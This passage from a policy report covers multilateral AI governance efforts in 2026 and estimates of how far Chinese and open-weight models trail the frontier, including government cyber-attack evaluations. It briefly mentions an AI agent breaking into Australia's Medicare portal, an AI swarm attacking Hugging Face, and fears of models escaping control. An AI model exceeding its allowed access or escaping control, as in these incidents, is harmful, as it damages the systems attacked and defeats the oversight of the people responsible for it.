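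A country that is behind in AI can also gain from preparing well. RAND argues that modest advantages in resilience could let a nation that loses the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later, and that these advantages matter more as the risks become more severe. This gives followers a reason to invest in defence without waiting for an agreement with the leader.

Adaptation does much less against an AI that its own developer cannot control. Defenders could still disconnect critical systems and limit what agents may do, which might contain something like the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. But if a superintelligence could find new weaknesses faster than people could fix them, the months of preparation would not help unless people also used them to find a way to control it. MAIM has a similar limit, since it would fail if rivals noticed the project only after it had finished.

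## The case for rules made by many states

Under the approaches described so far, the countries and companies that already lead would make most of the decisions. Many other governments want to help make the rules from the start. They have tried to do so through the United Nations (UN), a series of AI summits, a new organisation led by China, and the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the European Union.

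### Who should have a say

One argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how others manage it. Australia had no say in how OpenAI supervised the agent that broke into the country's Medicare portal. Developing countries also fear getting the harms of AI without many of the benefits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI puts the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. The panel thinks the divide is partly about influence over how AI develops, so cheap access to an American or Chinese chatbot would not close it.

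A second argument is that rules made by many states have more legitimacy. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in February 2026 that neither a handful of countries nor a few billionaires should decide the future of AI. Legitimacy also has practical value, because a government is more likely to enforce rules it helped write. But adding states does not automatically make a rule more democratic. In the UN General Assembly, for example, each state has one vote whether or not its citizens chose its government.

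The last argument is that the United States' lead over countries other than China may also be temporary. The United States has 75 times as much AI computing power as a country with 1% of the world's total. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it will fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and the smaller country could then train today's best American model without buying more chips. An agreement between only the United States and China would not cover that country.

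Such a country is also easier to bring in early, since it has no frontier developer to restrain and gives up little by accepting inspections. However, four years would give the two leaders time to make an agreement first and then extend it. The argument therefore supports leaving an agreement open to other states, but does not show that all of them must negotiate it together.

### China's position

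China bases its case on equality between states. Xi Jinping announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Under the initiative, China holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back and wants developing countries to have more influence. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

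These principles suit China's interests, since an equal right to develop AI would rule out American chip controls. But developing countries can have their own reasons to agree. China presents its cheap open-weight models as a public good, and a company in Nairobi or Jakarta can run one without asking permission from Washington or Beijing.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion among policy experts, some of whom thought China had done more to build other countries' skills by releasing models than by making diplomatic promises. They also saw Chinese companies becoming less open under commercial pressure. Countries that rely on these models have no guarantee that the releases will continue, which is one reason to want an agreement with China as well.

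### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Although the panel assesses evidence and has no power to make rules, the United States and Paraguay voted against its members when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026.

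In its first report, published in July 2026, the panel says that governments need evidence to act well, but that clear evidence may come too late. It finds that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Governments with opposite policies can therefore use the report more easily, but they have to decide for themselves how to act on the evidence.

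Governments discussed the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe this as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The American delegate, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union's delegate asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

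More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and public services) first. Most other groups put safety first. A body that follows its member governments' priorities might therefore spend more time on access to AI than on limits for frontier developers. Countries could accept safety rules in return for computing power and training, if somebody with computing power offered to share it.

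The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's mandate runs for three years. Among the experts whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise, some saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract. One suggested that the UN should coordinate existing institutions instead of writing new frameworks.

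Companies have also gained seats at these meetings. In July, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch a commission of about 44 members that includes both heads of state and executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The executives' knowledge is useful because governments can see little of what happens inside the companies. But anyone who objects to companies writing the rules has reason to be wary of this arrangement.

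### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year earlier. It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the ceremony, but the organisation is separate from the UN.

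The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. No member of the G7, seven large Western-aligned economies, signed. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts complained that few African countries took part and called the event more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The complaint about African participation is questionable, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), drawing on Reuters, counts ten African founders, about a third of the total.

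The second complaint is harder to answer, because a treaty can give an organisation legal status and a headquarters without giving it authority over anyone. WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's reporting mentions no power to test models, inspect data centres or penalise members.

One potential advantage of WAICO over the UN panel is the support of a government that controls frontier developers. If members agreed on safety tests and China applied them to companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, the organisation would affect frontier AI directly. But China could impose such tests without WAICO, and membership gives it no obvious new reason to do so.

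### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits since 2023. Their declarations are political commitments.

| Summit | What came out of it | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | A declaration recognising serious risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No leading AI country refused |
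| **Seoul, May 2024** | A leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement on risk, and safety promises by companies | Ten countries and the EU signed the declaration, 27 and the EU the statement, and 16 companies the promises | China |
| **Paris, February 2025** | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | A declaration on sharing AI's benefits, with voluntary initiatives | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI country refused |

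The United States and Britain had different reasons for refusing to sign the statement in Paris. Vice-President JD Vance warned there against paralysing AI with regulation. The British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States and China could both sign the New Delhi text because it required almost nothing of them.

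The most specific promises came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks explaining when they would consider a model too dangerous to develop or release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is such a framework, and the company's decision to drop its promise to pause shows how easily a developer can rewrite one.

Large groups find it hard to agree on anything demanding. Suppose each government, independently of the others, has a 95% chance of accepting a rule. Two governments would both accept it 90% of the time, 20 would all accept it 36% of the time, and 193 would all accept it about once in 20,000 attempts. Negotiators who need unanimity therefore remove whatever any government strongly dislikes. The General Assembly can avoid this by voting, as it did on the scientific panel, but states that lose the vote may ignore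 the result.

### The Carolina Principles

The United States used the G20's need for consensus to promote lighter regulation. On 1 September 2026, as ministers gathered in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, Reuters reported that, according to a White House official, Washington would press members not to create new organisations to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, observes that this request went further than a dispute over the content of rules, because it opposed creating bodies that could write them.

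The American technology adviser Michael Kratsios proposed a text called the Carolina Principles. He told ministers at a G-20 technology meeting not to treat every new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting*. Under this approach, new rules would deal only with novel situations, and existing law would cover the rest.

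All G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the principles the next day. Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, that the non-binding document calls on governments to regulate sector by sector, avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, and consider the downsides of delaying useful products. Leaders were due to adopt it in Florida in December.

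The official texts use softer language than news reports suggest. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers favour policies that promote innovation and allow "secure, reliable, trustworthy" deployment. Their detailed proposals on research and finance begin with "We aim to" in the text published by the G20 Research Group. The U.S. Department of Commerce's summary, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), covers research, commercialisation and trusted adoption but does not mention any restriction on new bodies. In a separate G20 statement from the same meeting, ministers accept "risk-based" approaches, a term the EU uses for its AI law.

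Governments with very different policies could therefore sign. The EU already had its AI Act and an office to enforce it. China endorsed the principles seven weeks after founding an AI organisation in Shanghai, so it evidently did not see them as a serious obstacle. Mint's *AI rules vs innovation* reports that Canada had planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen warned the meeting about recent attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination.

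The G20 cannot compel anybody to follow its principles, but they may still matter because, as Stan points out, governments cite G20 language when they act at home. A country that proposes a new AI regulator will now have to explain why it endorsed a text that reportedly advises against one.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it for an agreement on AI safety. Politico reported the plan in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, with Britain presenting itself as an honest broker. Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

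- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's immediate reason for calling for global action was a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute thought, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, which Burnham believed had involved AI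 tools, added to the urgency.

The plan has two stages, according to a summary of Politico's reporting by the Greek news site Enikos. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards, which AI companies could largely supervise themselves. It would later seek a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. An official familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", in which countries that agree go ahead without waiting for the rest. Another person involved said success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

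Burnham has little time. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, but he told the committee that waiting until then would be too late. At the growth rate the UN panel reports, AI agents would be able to handle software tasks three to eight times as large by then. Yet British officials expected little detailed discussion of AI at the December summit in Florida. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, said officials usually settle the outline of an agreement in meetings between December and March.

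Britain's main asset is technical knowledge. The country cannot match American or Chinese compute, but Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other governments, many of which could not test a frontier model themselves. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. A Labour MP, however, told Politico that the approach was a mess and that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

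The companies have been friendlier, at least towards voluntary principles. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia were at Buckingham Palace on 4 December when King Charles launched a set of them. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles make developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but are not meant to shape future regulation. Support for voluntary principles is weak evidence that the companies would accept mandatory independent checks.

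### The objection to centralized control

The American government objects to any global AI authority. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". His government argues that heavy regulation would prevent breakthroughs. A single world regulator could also impose the same mistake on every country, and states that censor their own citizens would help run it. At Chapel Hill, Huang similarly urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" instead of hypothetical harm.

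Defenders of the UN bodies can reply that these bodies control nobody and that the scientific panel does not even make recommendations. This answers the charge against the bodies as they are now, but critics may reasonably fear that a body will gain powers later. A better reply is that countries can share rules without a common regulator. For example, they could agree on common safety tests and leave each government to enforce them, which is roughly what Burnham's guardrails would allow.

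Huang's rule works well for harms that people can repair. After the Medicare breach, Australia could fix its website and write a law. The rule works badly when an AI escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon, because the first actual harm might be catastrophic. The UN panel's warning about late evidence applies to these cases.

Washington is willing to work with some large groups of countries. At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement in favour of AI growth. The Straits Times also notes that American aims largely match those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which are American. The American objection and China's support for equal rights are both self-interested, but that does not make either position wrong.

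### Rules without the United States

The United States, which has most of the leading developers, is outside WAICO, voted against the UN panel and resists new regulators. This is a practical problem even for governments that favor these bodies, because rules that don't cover OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

Other states can influence American companies by setting rules for their own markets. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, though Meta refused. Companies would find it harder to ignore a group of middle powers asking for the same tests than a single one. Some of these countries also supply things the industry needs, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines.

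However, market power works best on products that companies sell abroad, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was one OpenAI ran internally. If companies keep their strongest models for their own research, foreign customers will have little influence over them. Governments may also hesitate to impose conditions if they fear losing access to American models. After the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access, Tanner and colleagues report.

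The experts in their discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on specific matters, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. But other states can regulate future developers on their own territory without waiting for that cooperation. For example, Brazil, Japan and France could promise now to require safety tests and incident reports from anyone who trains a frontier model there. Such a promise would have little effect on the models of 2026, but it would cover some of the next developers to follow the leaders, before they caught up.

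## How far behind the followers are

The time governments have to write rules, whether between two states or among many, depends on how far behind the followers are. Most published estimates cover Chinese models or open-weight models, two groups that only partly overlap. Recent estimates of the lag mostly fall between four and eight months.

### How to count the months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures a follower's lag as *D − T*, where *D* is the follower's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which a leading model reached the same score.

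The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| **GPT-5.4 Pro** | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
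| **Kimi K2.6** | Moonshot AI (China) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| **GPT-5.5 Pro** | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

GPT-5 scored below Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored above it, so Kimi K2.6's lag is the five months between Gemini 3 Pro's release on 18 November and its own on 20 April. The best American model was 6.1 points ahead on the day Kimi K2.6 came out. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points but did not change the five-month lag.

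The measured lag also depends on which model the count starts from. Epoch AI found that, as of December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 narrowly passed it in late January 2026, so o3's lead over Chinese models lasted nine months. But Kimi K2.5 was less than six months behind when counted from GPT-5, the first American model to reach its score. The nine-month figure is the relevant one for a regulator who wants to know how long a particular dangerous model will stay unmatched.

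The gap in capability can also change while the lag in months stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. A four-month lag therefore meant a gap of less than 3 points at the old pace and means 5 points now. If a point represents the same amount of capability throughout the scale, a follower that has stayed four months behind is now almost twice as far behind in capability.

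News reports often give the gap as a percentage or a rank instead of in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at a record-low 6% in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, "the lowest on record", although Stanford HAI had already reported 2.7% for March. Ranks can change even faster. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

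### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service. Companies outside China also release open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama models.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent leading model that was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. That rule is generous, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher.

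The gap in points fits the longer figure better. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, the leaders need 6.4 months to gain 8 points.

Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models separately, using data from 2023 to December 2025. The Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In this comparison, Epoch treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point of each other. The average lag for open-weight models was four months, but because the rules and periods differ, this does not show that Chinese models are further behind than open-weight ones. The best Chinese models of spring 2026, such as Kimi K2.6, were open-weight, so by then largely the same models determined both lags.

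A more recent estimate for China comes from *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published in late 2026 by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It estimated that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models matched American scores from six and a half months earlier.

### Tests by the American and British governments

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It tested the model in April on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI then used a method from educational testing that treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

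*pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))*

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by about ten. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

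The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied greatly by subject. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, but these tests are too easy to show much difference between the models. On PortBench, where a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Two months later, a different Chinese model had a shorter lag. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

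Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a model released five months earlier.

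AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was more than seven months, outside the headline range. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stop because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill.

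Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 when the two governments tested it together in July. On average, it reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In tests on 41 real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The assessment does not give the lag in months.

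Results published since then are similar. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. A September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly found open-weight models about seven months behind.

### Why the estimates disagree

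DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier rather than eight. Developers choose which results to publish, and they can tune a model to well-known public tests without improving it much at other work. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so Epoch AI suspects that their developers do more of this tuning. If so, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

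Moonshot's Kimi K3 is another example. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that it also beat the top American models in one outside evaluator's test of building web pages. A week later, the government tests of hacking showed a wide gap. These results do not prove that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to the tests it did well on, because the model may be better at building web pages than at hacking.

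Private tests reduce the tuning problem, but outsiders can't fully check them. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of them to make sure it was running the model properly. AISI, which belongs to a different government, also found a lag of several months. It thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

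Unreleased models can bias the estimates in either direction. If an American company releases a model three months after finishing it, and a Chinese company releases a matching one six months later, a month after finishing it, the true lag is eight months (6 + 3 − 1). Epoch expects its estimates to understate the lag, since leading American companies sometimes hold back their best models. But nobody outside the companies knows either delay, and if a Chinese company waited longer than its American rival, the gap between releases would overstate the true lag.

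Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in cost. AISI compared Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both could solve reliably, and found that Opus cost $12.50 per task at list prices, while DeepSeek cost $0.28. CAISI found a smaller difference when it compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In 2025, by contrast, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance.

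A low price matters because an attacker can afford more attempts. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, seven attempts give a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷). A faster model can also make more attempts before defenders respond. A weaker but cheaper model can therefore be dangerous sooner than its lag suggests, though extra attempts do not help with a step it can never complete.

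### The trend since 2023

| Source and subject | Followers | Period or model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, general** | Chinese | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| **Epoch AI, general** | Open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average |
| **Epoch AI, general** | Open-weight | January to May 2026 | 4 on average (6 on the strict rule) |
| **CAISI, general** | Chinese | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
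| **CAISI, general** | Chinese | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| **AISI, cybersecurity** | Open-weight | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| **AISI, cybersecurity** | Open-weight, both Chinese | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| **Epoch AI, cybersecurity** | Open-weight, Chinese | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The largest fall came before 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it on Epoch's index until May 2024, 14 months later. Open-weight developers were slow too. On WeirdML, an independent test of machine-learning programming, Meta's Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek's R1 then came out only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. (Epoch's three-month average for open-weight models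 covers the period when they were still trying to match GPT-4, so its generous rule probably makes that figure too low.)

The lag has shown no clear trend since early 2025. AISI's range has narrowed, while Epoch's average for open-weight models has risen by a month, but the choice of rule changes that average by more than a month. CAISI's estimates of eight and six months are for models from different companies. Epoch's latest cybersecurity figure is near the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so this does not show that the lag is growing again.

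Some signs suggest that the lag might grow. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its July estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* forecast that the Chinese lag could reach nine months because of tighter limits on chips and distillation. The article also cites an index from Artificial Analysis on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. The gap was half as large in June, when GLM-5.2 had 51 points and the leader had 60, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its method, so the figures are not comparable.

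Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy organisation GovAI, observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the last year, while people have kept describing China as catching up. A steady lag can explain both. Every few months a Chinese company makes headlines by matching a recent American model, but by then American companies have a better one or soon release it.

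The evidence suggests that the lag fell from more than a year in early 2024 to roughly half a year, and has stayed fairly steady since. Because the leaders are improving faster than before 2024, a lag of the same length now means a wider gap in capability. Half a year is less than the nine months that the engineers in the earlier bargaining example needed to develop safeguards.

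## How a lead shrinks, and what could make it last

If Chinese developers stay about half a year behind while both countries improve, the things that help them catch up roughly balance the things that help the leader. Followers use the leader's ideas, models and outputs, and get chips where they can. The leader has more compute and money, and may soon have AI that does much of its research.

### Published research and staff who move

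The easiest way to catch up is to read published research. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and developers everywhere now use it. Keeping methods secret slows rivals but doesn't stop them. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but DeepSeek found a way to train its own reasoning model and described the method when it released R1. It helped that OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible.

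Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that modern transformer models, reasoning models and scaling laws (the regular relation between compute and performance) came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute. It predicts that developers with less compute will find new methods more slowly. Followers will therefore probably copy more big ideas than they invent, which makes it harder for them to take the lead.

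Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. This probably helps American companies catch up with one another more than it helps China. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. A writer for Epoch AI guesses that pay is one reason why the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. But China also trains many researchers at home. Anthropic's head of national security told the US Senate that this makes China's supply of talent less vulnerable than America's to changes in migration (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

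### Open-weight models

An open-weight release gives followers the capability as well as the idea, and the developer cannot take it back. The AI that people can use in a country with no frontier developer is therefore no further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model.

American companies borrow from Chinese models too. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 when it began fine-tuning its Inkling model. It could do this legally because Kimi is open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way.

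### Distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude against its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

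The US government then made similar accusations. In an April memo, White House technology adviser Kratsios warned that distillation could let foreign companies release products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models.

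China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The Inkling example supports its point about American companies. But Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the ministry did not say whether the six companies had broken anyone's terms.

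Two branches of the American government and a company with access to its own logs agree that large-scale distillation took place, though outsiders can't check evidence such as account records. They have shown much less about how far Chinese progress depends on it. Anthropic says it depends on distillation "in significant part". The blogger Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation gives a model a good start in learning to reason, but thinks it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending it would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers most because large technology companies have valuable data of their own.

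Distillation probably can't replace ordinary training, because it supplies too little data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 100 billion tokens from American models would be less than 1% of that total. But a small amount of good data can still matter a great deal late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools. Anthropic argues that distilling on this scale takes advanced chips, and that chip controls therefore limit it.

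American companies may not be able to stop distillation by guarding their own models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to rely more on strong open-weight models as teachers, and so to need Claude or GPT less. Those open-weight models would be several months behind the frontier, so cutting off access to American models could still lengthen the lag somewhat.

### Theft

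In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. Such secrets can save a lagging country some trial and error, but that country still needs chips and engineers to use them.

Stealing a finished model's weights would shrink a lead more. A thief with enough chips could run the model at once, so the lag for that capability would fall from months to days. But the thief would not get the leader's next model or the organisation that builds it. Public evidence about such thefts is poor, because a company may not notice one or may keep quiet about it. Benchmarks might not reveal a theft either, since a government could use a stolen model without releasing it.

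### Cheaper training

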